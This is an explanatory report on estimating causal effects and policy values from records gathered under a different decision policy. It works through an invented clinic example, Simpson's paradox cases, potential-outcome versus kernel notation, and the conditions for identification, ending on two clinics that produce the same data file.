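# Learning causal effects from data gathered under a different policy

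## Decisions, records and why raw comparisons mislead

Learning causal effects from data gathered under a different policy means estimating what an action would do from records in which someone or something else chose the actions. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a drug helps but have only the charts of patients whose doctors decided who got it. A news site may have only the logs from its old rule for picking headlines and want to know whether a new rule would draw more clicks. Machine-learning researchers call the task off-policy evaluation when they want to estimate how well a given decision rule would do, and off-policy learning when they want to find a good one. Statisticians and epidemiologists call much the same task causal inference from observational data.

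An experiment would often give cleaner evidence, but experiments take a lot of time and resources. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain that the designers of the Bing search engine's advertising system could not try every idea on live users because each trial needed a finished implementation, ran for a couple of months and used up limited traffic. *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?* adds that cost and ethics often rule out trials in intensive care. So people use records of past decisions instead. But whoever made those decisions usually had reasons for them, and those reasons often bear on the outcome too.

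### The parts of a decision

A *context* is whatever the decision-maker knows before choosing, such as how ill a patient is. An *action* is what the decision-maker does, such as putting one article rather than another at the top of a news page. The *outcome* is the result that matters. For a program that plays the board game Go, it is a win or a loss.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. "Always treat" is a policy, and so is "treat severe patients with probability 0.9 and mild patients with probability 0.1".

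The simplest setting, called a contextual bandit, has one decision at a time. In the now standard description, which *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) uses, the agent observes a context, picks an action according to its policy and gets an outcome, and the learner later receives a fixed set of these triples. Go does not fit this setting because each move changes the position the player faces next. Bottou and colleagues treat such games as a chain of contextual bandits in which each context depends on the earlier contexts and actions.

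*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) documents a real version of the news recommender. It studies the panel on the Yahoo front page that featured one article from a pool that editors kept refreshing. The context was information about the visitor and the articles, the action was the choice of article, and the outcome was whether the visitor clicked. The log records this outcome only for the featured article, and has no outcome for the other articles in the pool.

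The *logging policy* is the rule that chose the actions in a log. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, it is also called the behaviour policy. If a Go program learns from old games between human masters, the masters' way of choosing moves is the logging policy. The *target policy* is the rule whose results we want to know, such as a new ranking formula that the news site has not yet switched on. The *value* of a policy is the average outcome if that policy made all the decisions. For the Go program, the value is its win rate if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

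The *propensity* is the probability with which the logging policy chose an action, given the context. A news site that picks evenly among twenty articles gives each a propensity of 1/20. (Medical statisticians usually keep the phrase "propensity score" for the probability of receiving treatment, so an untreated patient's logged action has a probability of one minus the score.)

A *confounder* is something that influenced both the action and the outcome. Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a meditation app that lowers its users' stress and also advertises a multivitamin. People who take the vitamin will be less stressed than people who don't, so vitamin use helps predict stress, but giving someone the vitamin would not reduce their stress.

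### A clinic that treats its sickest patients most often

Take an invented clinic with two kinds of patient and one treatment.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Chance of treatment under the logging policy | Recovery without treatment | Recovery with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Treatment helps everybody here. It adds 0.1 to a mild patient's chance of recovery and 0.3 to a severe patient's.

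Now suppose the doctors see 1,000 patients. They treat 50 mild patients, of whom 45 recover, and 450 severe ones, of whom 225 recover, so 270 of the 500 treated patients recover (54%). They leave 450 mild patients untreated, of whom 360 recover, and 50 severe ones, of whom 10 recover, so 370 of the 500 untreated patients recover (74%). An analyst then gets a file that records only whether each patient was treated and whether they recovered. In that file, the treatment appears to lower the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points.

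The value of a policy π shows how far off this is. Write P(x) for the share of patients in context x, π(a|x) for the probability that the policy takes action a there, and r(x, a) for the average outcome if it does. Then

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a|x) r(x, a).

Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. Treating no one gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. The true average effect is therefore +0.20, while the apparent effect is −0.20. The two are the same size only by coincidence. The logging policy gives 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.64, which agrees with the 640 recoveries in the file.

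The raw comparison is negative because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. Nine in ten of them were severe, while nine in ten of the untreated patients were mild. Without any treatment, the treated group would have recovered at a rate of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, compared with 0.74 for the untreated group, a difference of −0.48. Treatment raised the treated group's recovery rate by 0.28, so the raw difference is −0.48 + 0.28 = −0.20. Data from more patients would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

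An analyst who trusted that number would advise the clinic to stop treating patients, expecting the recovery rate to rise to 74%, but it would fall to 50%.

If the doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, both groups would have been half mild and half severe, and the raw comparison would have given the right answer, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. But tossing a coin has a value of only 0.60, so about 40 fewer of every 1,000 patients would recover than under the doctors' ordinary practice. This loss is the ethical objection to experiments, and it applies here even though the doctors' practice falls well short of the best policy.

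The clinic example is invented, but the same pattern occurs in real data. Bottou and colleagues describe a 1980s comparison of two kidney stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93% to 87%) and among patients with large stones (73% to 69%). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had sent most of the patients with large stones, which were harder to treat, to surgery. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

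Epidemiologists call the clinic's problem *confounding by indication*, meaning that the reason for giving the treatment is also a cause of the outcome. *Do Treatment Quality Indicators Predict Cardiovascular Outcomes in Patients with Diabetes?* adjusts for a long list of patient characteristics, mainly because sicker patients tend to get more aggressive treatment and may still do worse. *Bias in pharmacoepidemiologic studies using secondary health care databases*, a review of 117 articles, found that 74 mentioned confounding and 38 mentioned confounding by indication, the form mentioned most often. These counts measure how often researchers raise the problem, not how often it has spoiled a result.

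Automated systems produce confounded records just as doctors do. Bottou and colleagues measured how often users clicked on the second advertisement from the top in about 4,000 Bing result pages. Users clicked on it 6.2% of the time when the system had given the top advertisement a low estimated chance of a click, and 7.5% when it had given the top one a high estimate, so a strong top advertisement seems to help the one below. But when they split the pages by the system's estimate for the second advertisement, the direction reversed in both halves. Users clicked on the second advertisement less often when the top one had a high estimate, both where the second had a low estimate (4.8% against 5.1%) and where it had a high one (15.6% against 18.1%). The likely confounder is what the user wanted, because a person who is out to buy something clicks more on everything. Nobody logs what the user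 wanted, the estimate for the second advertisement is only a stand-in for it, and Bottou and colleagues concede that some other unknown confounder could reverse the conclusion again. The gaps in both of these real examples are also small enough for chance to have produced them, so they are better evidence of how a reversal comes about than of which surgery or page layout is best.

The problem is easier in the invented clinic because severity is on file, and the doctors sometimes treated mild patients and sometimes left severe ones untreated. An analyst with the full file can therefore recover the +0.20 effect, for example by reweighting the records.

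### Prediction, intervention and hindsight

The figure of 54% is a correct *prediction* of how often treated patients will recover while the old policy stays in place. If the clinic's manager learns only that a patient has received treatment, she should lower her forecast of recovery from 64% to 54%, because treatment is a sign of severe illness. A forecaster can use such a sign without caring why it works. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, give a medical example in which a past hospital stay may help to predict which heart patients will die, but this does not imply that closing the wards would save lives.

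The forecast holds only while the doctors keep choosing whom to treat as they did before. If the clinic starts to treat everyone, recovery among treated patients rises from 54% to 70%, even though the drug has not changed.

A question about *intervention* asks what would happen under a new policy. The values 0.70 and 0.50 answer such questions, as does 0.65, the value of treating only the severe patients. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in their lecture notes *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, point out that an estimate from a log describes what would have happened if the target policy had been in use during the period of the log. The estimate applies to the future only if conditions stay the same. If four in five of next year's patients were severe, treating everyone would yield 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 instead of 0.70, even if the treatment worked exactly as well as before.

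*Hindsight* is about one particular case. A severe patient received the treatment and recovered; would she have recovered without it? The clinic's recovery rates can't answer this. Suppose that 20% of severe patients recover with or without treatment, 30% recover only with it and 50% never recover. This matches the rates in the table, 0.5 with treatment and 0.2 without, and it means that 40% of the severe patients who recovered on treatment would have recovered anyway. But the rates would be the same if 50% recovered only with treatment, 20% recovered only *without* it because it harms them, and 30% never recovered. In that case, none of the patients who recovered on treatment would have recovered untreated. Even a perfect randomized trial couldn't distinguish these two cases, because it also sees each patient under only one action. A clinic can choose the policy that maximises recoveries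 without knowing which case holds, but a court deciding whether a doctor's choice harmed a particular patient needs to know.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange the same three kinds of question in a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose levels are called seeing, doing and imagining. A driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about doing. If she later wonders whether braking hard prevented the accident, she is asking about imagining. Writers use the word "counterfactual" for both, which causes confusion. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, explains that in most work on off-policy evaluation the word refers to the average result of deploying another policy, while answering the question about a particular individual requires a full model of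 how outcomes come about.

### One problem under several names

Statistics, epidemiology and reinforcement learning each developed methods for this problem, for a long time separately. Hernán and colleagues write that each discipline began with its own causal questions, terms and favourite techniques, and that a unified theory had emerged by the start of this century. That unification seems to have largely excluded reinforcement learning, since Bareinboim and colleagues still describe it and causal inference as fields that developed with virtually no interaction.

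Part of the explanation is probably that reinforcement learning developed around games. A Go program is given the rules and the full state of the board, and it can play as many games against itself as its budget allows. Each game is an experiment, so researchers have little need to draw causal conclusions from someone else's records. Rawat calls this "simulator omnipotence" and notes that for such researchers the scarce resource is computing power. The advantage disappears when the only data are a fixed set of records from a hospital or a shop. Bannon and colleagues argue that off-policy evaluation and the estimation of treatment effects are then two approaches to the same problem. The tools also overlap, and Agarwal and Kakade trace the basic weighting method of off-policy evaluation back to work by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

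| Plain description | Statistics | Epidemiology | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision-maker knew | Covariates | Patient characteristics, history | Context, state |
| What it did | Treatment | Exposure, treatment | Action, arm |
| What came of it | Outcome, response | Outcome | Reward; return, when summed over time |
| Rule behind the records | Assignment mechanism, propensity score | Prescribing practice | Logging policy, behaviour policy |
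| Rule under study | Decision rule | Treatment strategy, treatment regime | Target policy |
| Average result of that rule | Mean potential outcome | Mean outcome under the regime | Value |
| Estimating it from old records | Causal inference from observational data | Observational study of treatment effects | Off-policy evaluation |

These matches are loose, so mistakes are easy to make. *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?* (2025) rightly describes an observational study as a special case of off-policy evaluation, but then equates the average treatment effect with the value of a policy that assigns treatment at random. In the clinic, the coin-tossing policy has a value of 0.60, while the average treatment effect, which is the value of always treating minus the value of never treating, is 0.20. The word "policy" can also mislead economists, to whom it suggests a tax schedule or an interest-rate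 rule. The label "off-policy", as Rawat stresses, means only that the rule that produced the data differs from the rule under study. It does not indicate whether the data can support a conclusion about the rule under study.

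## Writing the question as potential outcomes or as Markov kernels

The clinic's true effect of +0.20 came from a table of recovery rates that a real analyst would not have. To estimate the effect from records, she must first define it precisely and state how it relates to the columns in the data. She can do this in either of two common notations. With potential outcomes, she gives each patient one outcome for every possible action, including those not taken. With Markov kernels, she describes the clinic as a few probability tables and replaces one of them when the policy changes. Both notations usually give the same value for a policy. They differ on questions about individual patients, and statisticians still disagree about whether those questions are useful to a decision-maker.

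### One outcome for every action

Let X be a patient's context, A the action the doctors took and R the outcome. The *potential outcome* R(a) is the outcome the patient would have if the doctors took action a, whether or not they did. Each clinic patient has two potential outcomes, R(1) with treatment and R(0) without it. Each equals 1 if the patient would recover with that action and 0 if not.

The file has only one outcome per patient. The *consistency rule* links it to the potential outcomes:

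R = R(A).

A treated patient's recorded outcome is therefore her R(1), and her R(0) is unknown. With two actions, the rule becomes R = A·R(1) + (1 − A)·R(0). Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, describe the standard version, in which all of a patient's potential outcomes exist together as random variables and the recorded outcome is a fixed function of them and the action.

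Writing R(a) with a single action in the brackets assumes that a patient's outcome doesn't depend on what the doctors did for other patients. David, Cochran and Zayas-Cabán (2023), in *Unveiling Bias in Sequential Decision Making*, study a case where it does. In the emergency department of a large academic hospital, a doctor at the door sends each patient either to an ordinary room or to an area for less urgent cases. Using data from 27,831 visits, they conclude that sending one patient to the less urgent area significantly affects the care of later patients. A later patient's potential outcome must then be indexed by all the decisions made before her as well as by her own action. After ten earlier patients with two choices each, she would have 1,024 versions of R(a) for each a. The clinic in this report has no such spillovers.

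The value of a policy π is now

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|X) R(a) ],

where E is the average over patients. For each patient, weight each potential outcome by the probability that the policy gives to that action, add these up, and then average over everybody. Under the policy that treats only severe patients, a mild patient contributes R(0) and a severe one R(1), so the value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. No analyst can compute the formula directly, because it uses potential outcomes that the file doesn't contain.

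### Swapping one kernel

A *Markov kernel* is a function that takes an input and returns a probability distribution over outputs. *Decision making, symmetry and structure* (Johnston, Ong and Williamson, 2025) defines a kernel M as a function that assigns a number M(B|x) to each input x and each set of outputs B. For a fixed x, these numbers must form a probability distribution, and for a fixed B, they must vary measurably with x. The measurability condition always holds when there are finitely many inputs and each counts as a separate event. In that case, any table with a row for each input is a kernel if its entries are nonnegative and each row adds up to 1.

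The clinic needs a context distribution and two kernels:

- p(x), the share of patients in context x (written P(x) earlier);
- π(a|x), the policy kernel, from contexts to actions;
- k(r|x, a), the outcome kernel, from a context and an action to outcomes.

Multiplying them gives the probability of a complete record, p(x) π(a|x) k(r|x, a). A record of a severe patient who received treatment and recovered has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, which matches the 225 such patients in the file. To ask about a new policy π′, replace π with π′ and keep p and k as they were. If the clinic treats everyone, the same kind of record has probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. The earlier formula for the value keeps its form, with the average outcome r(x, a) written out from k:

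V(π′) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π′(a|x) Σᵣ r k(r|x, a).

The argument depends on p and k staying the same when the policy changes. If the data have no severity column, an analyst can estimate only an outcome kernel that depends on the action alone, and that kernel changes with the policy. Its value of 0.54 for treated patients is an average of the rates for severe and mild cases, weighted by their shares among patients treated under the old policy, so she can't assume it holds under a new one.

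Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, writes this condition compactly by adding a variable F for the regime, meaning the arrangement under which someone chooses the actions. F = 1 means that everybody gets the treatment, F = 0 means that nobody does, and F = ∅ means that some outside source, here the doctors, chooses. F has no probability distribution, since nobody draws the regime at random. If the distribution of R given A is the same in every regime, he writes R ⫫ F | A. This independence fails in the clinic, but R ⫫ F | (A, X), which also conditions on severity X, holds because a treated severe patient recovers with probability 0.5 in any regime.

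The do-operator fits in here as a special case. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, give the usual definition, in which do(a) fixes a variable at the value a and lets the rest of the system run as before. On a causal graph, this removes every arrow that points into the fixed variable. In the kernel notation, do(a) replaces π with a kernel that gives a probability 1 in every context. For the treated,

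P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70,

P(recovery | treated) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54.

Both lines use the same outcome kernel. The weights in the upper line are the shares of mild and severe patients in the population, and those in the lower line are the shares among patients the doctors chose to treat.

Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, makes the same distinction between seeing a man earn a college degree by his own choice and ability and forcing him to get one. A bet on his income that is sensible in one case may not be sensible in the other.

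### When the two notations give the same value

The kernel formula uses k, which an analyst can estimate from the file, while the potential-outcome formula uses R(a), which she mostly can't see. The following steps lead from one formula to the other.

1. Average within each context. Since π looks only at the context, V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) E[R(a) | X = x].
2. Restrict to patients who actually got action a. If there is no hidden confounding, this changes nothing: E[R(a) | X = x] = E[R(a) | X = x, A = a].
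3. Apply the consistency rule. Among those patients R(a) is the recorded outcome, so the average equals E[R | X = x, A = a].
4. That average is Σᵣ r k(r|x, a), with k read off the file. Put it back into the formula of step 1 and the kernel formula appears.

Step 2 also needs overlap, because if the doctors never took action a in context x, there are no such patients to average over. The next section covers how to judge both conditions. For severe patients in the clinic, step 3 only requires counting. 225 of 450 treated patients recovered, so E[R(1) | severe] = 0.5, and 10 of 50 untreated patients did, so E[R(0) | severe] = 0.2.

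Richardson and Robins prove a much more general version, with many variables and several interventions, by essentially the same argument. They also show that the consistency rule above, which applies to each patient, can be weakened. It is enough that, among patients who would have received a anyway, the distribution of outcomes is the same whether or not someone imposes a. They then match the two notations term by term, so that the outcome R(a) in one corresponds to R in the regime F = a in the other. After some repairs to Dawid's version, they find the two theories identical except for the labels on the variables.

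### The share of patients the treatment harms

The potential-outcome notation does go further in one respect. It puts R(0) and R(1) side by side for the same patient, so an analyst can ask how often they occur in each combination. Take the severe patients and call h the share whom treatment harms, meaning those who would recover without it but not with it. The recovery rates of 0.2 and 0.5 fix the other shares once h is given:

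| Type of severe patient | R(0) | R(1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment harms | 1 | 0 | h |
| Recovers either way | 1 | 1 | 0.2 − h |
| Treatment cures | 0 | 1 | 0.3 + h |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 − h |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2, and every value in between produces the same kernels. The two cases in the earlier discussion of hindsight are the ends of this range. If R(0) and R(1) were independent, h would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. By the same reasoning, the harmed share of mild patients lies between 0 and 0.1. An analyst who wants a single number has to assume something about the joint distribution, for instance that treatment never harms anyone, which sets h to 0. She can state that assumption clearly in potential outcomes but can't check it against recovery rates.

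Dawid thinks a decision-maker should do without potential outcomes. His example is a person deciding whether to take two aspirins for a headache. She needs a probability distribution for how long the headache will last if she takes them, another for how long it will last if she doesn't, and a measure of how bad each duration would be. She calculates the expected loss under each distribution and chooses the option with the smaller loss. She doesn't need to know how the two durations are related. The same is true if she is unsure of the distributions and has only prior beliefs about their averages, since any correlation between those beliefs doesn't affect either expected loss. Once she has data, such a correlation could make untreated headaches informative about treated ones, but with enough treated cases she can ignore that too. Dawid calls splitting the response into two "entirely unnecessary"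 for his purposes, and he would rename most of causal inference "assisted decision making".

Richardson and Robins partly agree, and make a similar complaint that structural causal models with independent error terms can give answers that no randomized experiment on the observed variables could. Their own graphs rely on assumptions about one joint intervention at a time and make none about how R(0) and R(1) combine. Potential-outcome notation can therefore be used without assuming anything about h.

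Richardson and Robins's reply to Dawid is mostly about the treatment a patient *would have received* if nobody had intervened, a variable that Dawid's newer theory includes and his earlier one did not. To show why it matters, they imagine a maker of dietary supplements whose customers have lower cholesterol than other people, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the supplement. The firm pays a company to run a trial and makes clear that it wants the same result. The company alters the cholesterol software until the trial produces it. The distribution of cholesterol given supplement use is now the same in both regimes, so R ⫫ F | A holds, though the data are confounded and the trial is rigged. With the extra variable in the model, the theory can distinguish this case from one in which an honest trial agrees with the customer data. The theory also needs the variable to define the effect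 of treatment on the people who would ordinarily get it, such as the +0.28 for the clinic's treated group. Since the variable's value is settled before anyone decides to intervene, Richardson and Robins find it hard to see why the outcomes under different interventions shouldn't also belong to one joint distribution.

Dawid seems to be right about choosing a policy by its average outcome. A severe patient's chance of recovery is 0.5 with treatment and 0.2 without it, whatever h is. But his result assumes that the loss depends only on the outcome that actually occurs. A doctor might think that harming a patient who would have recovered untreated is three times as bad as failing to cure one who wouldn't have. She would score the treatment of severe patients as (0.3 + h) − 3h = 0.3 − 2h, which falls from 0.3 to −0.1 as h rises from 0 to 0.2. Her decision therefore depends on the joint distribution,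 which she can't get from the records. Whether her way of counting harm is reasonable is an ethical question that the choice of notation can't settle.

### Options, and the actions they lead to

Usually the decision-maker can't fully control the action, although we have assumed so far that she can. The clinic's manager can issue a guideline that tells the doctors to treat everyone, but whether a given patient receives the treatment then depends on the doctors, the available stock and the patient. Johnston and colleagues build their theory around this difference between what the decision-maker chooses and what is done. In their theory, a *decision model* consists of a set of options, a set of possible results and a Markov kernel that gives a probability distribution over the results for each option.

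The options have no probabilities. A forecast of her own choice would be of no use to the decision-maker, because she doesn't know what she will choose when she starts deliberating and has already chosen when she finishes. Leaving out these probabilities also keeps her from treating her own choice as evidence, a mistake discussed in a later section. The recorded action, however, is an ordinary random variable whose distribution depends on the option she picks.

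Their running example is a writer who must decide between a romance and a science fiction novel. She has a large dataset of other people's books that records each book's genre as judged by the bookseller, its first-year sales and the average sales of its author's earlier books. Among authors whose past sales match hers, romances sell better. Using a causal discovery method, she has obtained a graph from which she can compute the effect of do(genre = romance). But her option is to try to write a romance, and she may know little about the genre and write a bad one. She could also write an obvious science fiction novel in a way that makes the bookseller's algorithm label it a romance, and nobody would expect the graph to predict that book's sales. She therefore needs a justification for treating her option as an intervention on genre.

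One sufficient assumption is *conditionally independent and identical responses*. Let each record have an input D (here genre and past sales) and an output Y (sales), and include the writer's own future book as one more record. The assumption is that, for some unknown response function H and whichever option she takes, P(Yᵢ | Dᵢ, H) is the same for every record i, and the other records add nothing to the prediction of Yᵢ once H and Dᵢ are given. This extends the usual statistical assumption of independent and identically distributed data to data that someone's choices affect. If it holds, she can learn from the existing records how sales depend on genre and past sales, and she needs to know only that trying to write a romance makes a romance more likely and leaves her past sales as they are.

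It is plausible for a light switch or a piece of software. For book sales she would need an argument, most naturally one from symmetry. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that treating observations as draws from one unknown distribution amounts to saying that their order doesn't matter. Johnston and colleagues look for the corresponding symmetry here, but it is more awkward.

Swapping records is not enough, as they show with a machine that has two arms, one that always pays $100 and one that never pays. Two people pull one arm each, and an onlooker sees their choices but not the payouts. The first person knows which arm pays, and the second picks at random. If the first pulls arm 0 and the second pulls arm 1, the onlooker can be sure that arm 1 paid nothing. If the pulls are swapped, so that the first person pulls arm 1, the onlooker can be sure that arm 1 paid $100. The order of the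 records matters even though the machine works the same way for everyone, because an informed person's choice is evidence about the machine, just as a doctor's prescription is evidence about the patient.

The right symmetry must therefore hold after conditioning on something that makes such clues redundant, such as which arm pays. It must also exclude spillovers. Giving $100 to one person makes that person $100 richer, but giving $100 to everybody causes inflation, even though the people are interchangeable. Johnston and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a symmetry that meets both requirements is equivalent to identical responses.

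If the symmetry holds and the writer has unlimited records of other people's books, then learning the sales of 999 of her own books must not change her forecast for the next one. Hardly anyone would accept that, because her own books, written by the same person under similar conditions, ought to be a better guide than strangers' books. They might turn out not to be, but she shouldn't assume that at the start. Much the same applies to a hospital that wants to pool its own trial with another hospital's charts.

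### Precedent

Johnston and colleagues propose a weaker assumption, called *precedent*. Informally, someone has already done anything the decision-maker can do, in any circumstances in which she might do it, and the consequences are in the data. She doesn't have to know which records those are. Formally, there is a hidden input E as well as the recorded input, and the response to the pair is the same in every record, including her own. Any combination of the two inputs that can arise from her choice must also have positive probability in the existing data.

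The clinic without its severity column satisfies this. Severity is the hidden input, and the doctors have treated both mild and severe patients, so a policy of treating everyone would create no new kind of case. The analyst still can't get 0.70 from the file, because precedent guarantees that the file contains the relevant cases but gives her no way to weight them.

To go further, the analyst needs a recorded variable Z that comes before the action and varies with it. Suppose the clinic sees 500 of its 1,000 patients in a morning session, where 100 are severe, and the other 500 in an evening session, where 400 are severe. The doctors follow their usual policy in both. In the morning they treat 130 patients and 81 recover (62%), while in the evening they treat 370 and 189 recover (51%). These add up to the 270 recoveries among 500 treated patients in the original file. Because the recovery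 rate among treated patients differs between sessions, the analyst can tell that something other than treatment affects recovery, even though nobody recorded severity.

Now suppose the rates had been equal. She would like to conclude that the hidden input makes no difference once she knows the action. Johnston and colleagues prove such a theorem for variables with discrete values. It requires precedent, exact independence of the outcome from Z given the recorded input, and a condition they call absolute continuity of conditionals. The last condition means that, given the rest of the model, her beliefs about how the recorded input depends on Z and the hidden input assign zero probability to any set of possibilities with zero volume. Roughly, the proof is that if the hidden input did affect the outcome, the rates could agree across the values of Z only if certain probabilities satisfied a polynomial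 equation exactly. The solutions have zero volume, so she gives them probability zero. The recorded input and the outcome therefore have identical responses, and she may treat her option as an intervention on the recorded input.

Their example is about body weight. People may see a dietician, a sports coach, a family doctor, a surgeon or nobody. If people with the same body mass index die at the same rate in all these groups, the way they reached that weight seems not to matter to mortality. The inference fails if nearly everyone ends up dieting whichever professional they see, because the data then vary too little to reveal a difference. It also fails if surgery is worse than dieting but surgeons' patients happen to be just healthy enough to hide it. The technical condition rules out coincidences of this second kind.

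It is unclear how much this helps in practice. The theorem requires exact independence, but real data can show only approximate independence. The hidden input might also be unrelated to the recorded one in the old data. Z would then carry no information about the hidden input, and a new choice or a change of circumstances could still shift that input and alter the outcome. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest, as future work, testing the predictions on datasets where the independence roughly holds and reliable experiments also exist. They consider precedent better motivated than the assumption that actions are interventions, but say this is a judgement call. Their judgement seems reasonable for the treatment of a common illness but doubtful for anything new.

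### Which notation to use

Kernels are usually the better choice for comparing policies by their average results. The analyst has to state which tables she is keeping, and most mistakes in this kind of work come from keeping a table that shouldn't have been kept. Kernels also work well for systems that are awkward to model. David and colleagues use them to model an emergency department, where even the number of patients is random, and then check that the model satisfies the consistency rule.

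Potential outcomes are the better choice for questions about particular people, such as whether the treatment harmed this patient, how many patients it harms, or what it did for those who would normally get it. If the answer depends on the joint distribution of R(0) and R(1), the analyst should report the full range of values consistent with the data, such as 0 to 0.2, or state the assumption that narrows it. Potential outcomes also help when discussing hidden confounding with a doctor, because "would the patients you treated have done worse anyway?" is a question about R(0) that a doctor can answer from experience.

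A decision model is worth the extra work when the decision-maker doesn't directly control the action recorded in the data. A manager who can only issue guidelines should model the guideline as her option and the prescription as one of its results. If half the doctors ignore it, a guideline to treat everyone will not raise the recovery rate to 0.70, even if she has estimated the drug's effect accurately.

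## Deciding whether the records can answer the question

An analyst with the clinic's full file can get the right answer by counting, but only because the invented clinic meets certain conditions. Real records often don't meet them, and then collecting more of the same records doesn't help. The value of a policy is *identified* if the joint distribution of contexts, actions and outcomes determines it uniquely (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2022, *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*). An analyst should check that the value is identified before choosing an estimator, because an estimator will produce a number either way.

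### The four conditions

*Consistency*, the rule R = R(A), fails when one label covers different actions. If the clinic's file records "treated" both for patients who took a drug for ten days and for patients who stopped after three, R(1) has no single meaning. A policy that ensures patients finish the course could then do better than an estimate from the file. An analyst can check for this problem only if someone logged the different versions of the treatment.

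Statisticians call the absence of spillovers between patients *no interference*. The emergency department in the previous section violated this condition, and online rankings can violate it too. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common estimator that handles each position on a page separately. It works only if users' responses to an item don't depend on the other items on the page. An analyst can avoid that assumption by treating the whole page as one action, but ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders and a log will contain few of them. If the actions taken on other units varied for recorded reasons, the analyst can check for interference by testing whether a unit's outcomes varied with those actions.

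*No hidden confounding* means that, among patients with the same recorded context, the doctors' choice of treatment is independent of the potential outcomes. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) calls this unconfoundedness and writes it as {R(a)} ⫫ A | X; statisticians also call it ignorability. It fails if a doctor treats a patient because she looks grey but doesn't record that she did. It can't be tested from the records, because they don't show how treated patients would have fared without treatment. It holds by design if the logging policy is a computer program and the log contains everything the program used.

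*Overlap* requires that π₀(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0, where π₀ is the logging policy and π the target policy. Tamano gives typical reasons for failure, such as clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for some patients and advertising systems that never show an ad outside set criteria. Overlap can also fail for permitted actions. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper on software agents, points out that an agent may be authorized to use a tool that the logging policy never tried.

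Overlap is the easiest condition to check. If the log includes propensities, the analyst can read them. If not, she has to count how often each action was taken in similar cases, and a count of zero can mislead because the action may just be rare. For example, doctors who leave one in twenty severe patients untreated will still treat 50 in a row about 8% of the time.

The last two conditions are often hard to satisfy together. Doctors vary in what they do, which helps overlap, but they act on things they don't record. Software has known inputs but often picks the same action whenever those inputs are the same. Adding columns to the context makes hidden confounding less likely but reduces overlap. Ten yes-or-no columns create 1,024 possible groups, so with 1,000 patients, many groups will contain nobody who got a given action.

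### Where the proof uses each condition

The four steps in the previous section that led from potential outcomes to kernels are also the proof that these conditions identify the value of a policy. They end in the formula

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a|x) E[R | X = x, A = a].

The proof assumes from the start that there is no interference, since otherwise R(a) would have to include other patients' actions. Overlap and no hidden confounding then let the analyst replace the average of R(a) over everyone in context x with the average over those who got action a. Terms with π(a|x) = 0 drop out, so overlap has to hold only for actions the target policy would take. Finally, consistency lets the analyst replace R(a) with the recorded outcome R.

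Every term on the right-hand side now comes from the records or the definition of the policy. In the clinic, the value of treating everyone is 0.5 × 45/50 + 0.5 × 225/450 = 0.70, and the value of treating no one is 0.5 × 360/450 + 0.5 × 10/50 = 0.50.

An analyst who ignores severity misestimates the effect because she averages each outcome over only the patients who got that action, instead of over all patients. R(1) averages 0.70 over all patients but 0.54 over the treated ones, so her figure is 0.16 too low. R(0) averages 0.50 over all patients but 0.74 over the untreated ones, so her figure is 0.24 too high. Together these errors shift her estimate by −0.40, so she gets −0.20 when the true effect is +0.20.

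### Two clinics with the same file

If someone deleted the severity column, no method could recover +0.20 from the remaining records. To see why, imagine a second clinic where severity plays no part. Every patient there has a 0.54 chance of recovery with treatment and a 0.74 chance without it, and the doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Treated and recovered | 0.27 | 0.27 |
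| Treated, did not recover | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Untreated, did not recover | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Value of treating everyone | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Value of treating no one | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Average effect of treatment | +0.20 | −0.20 |

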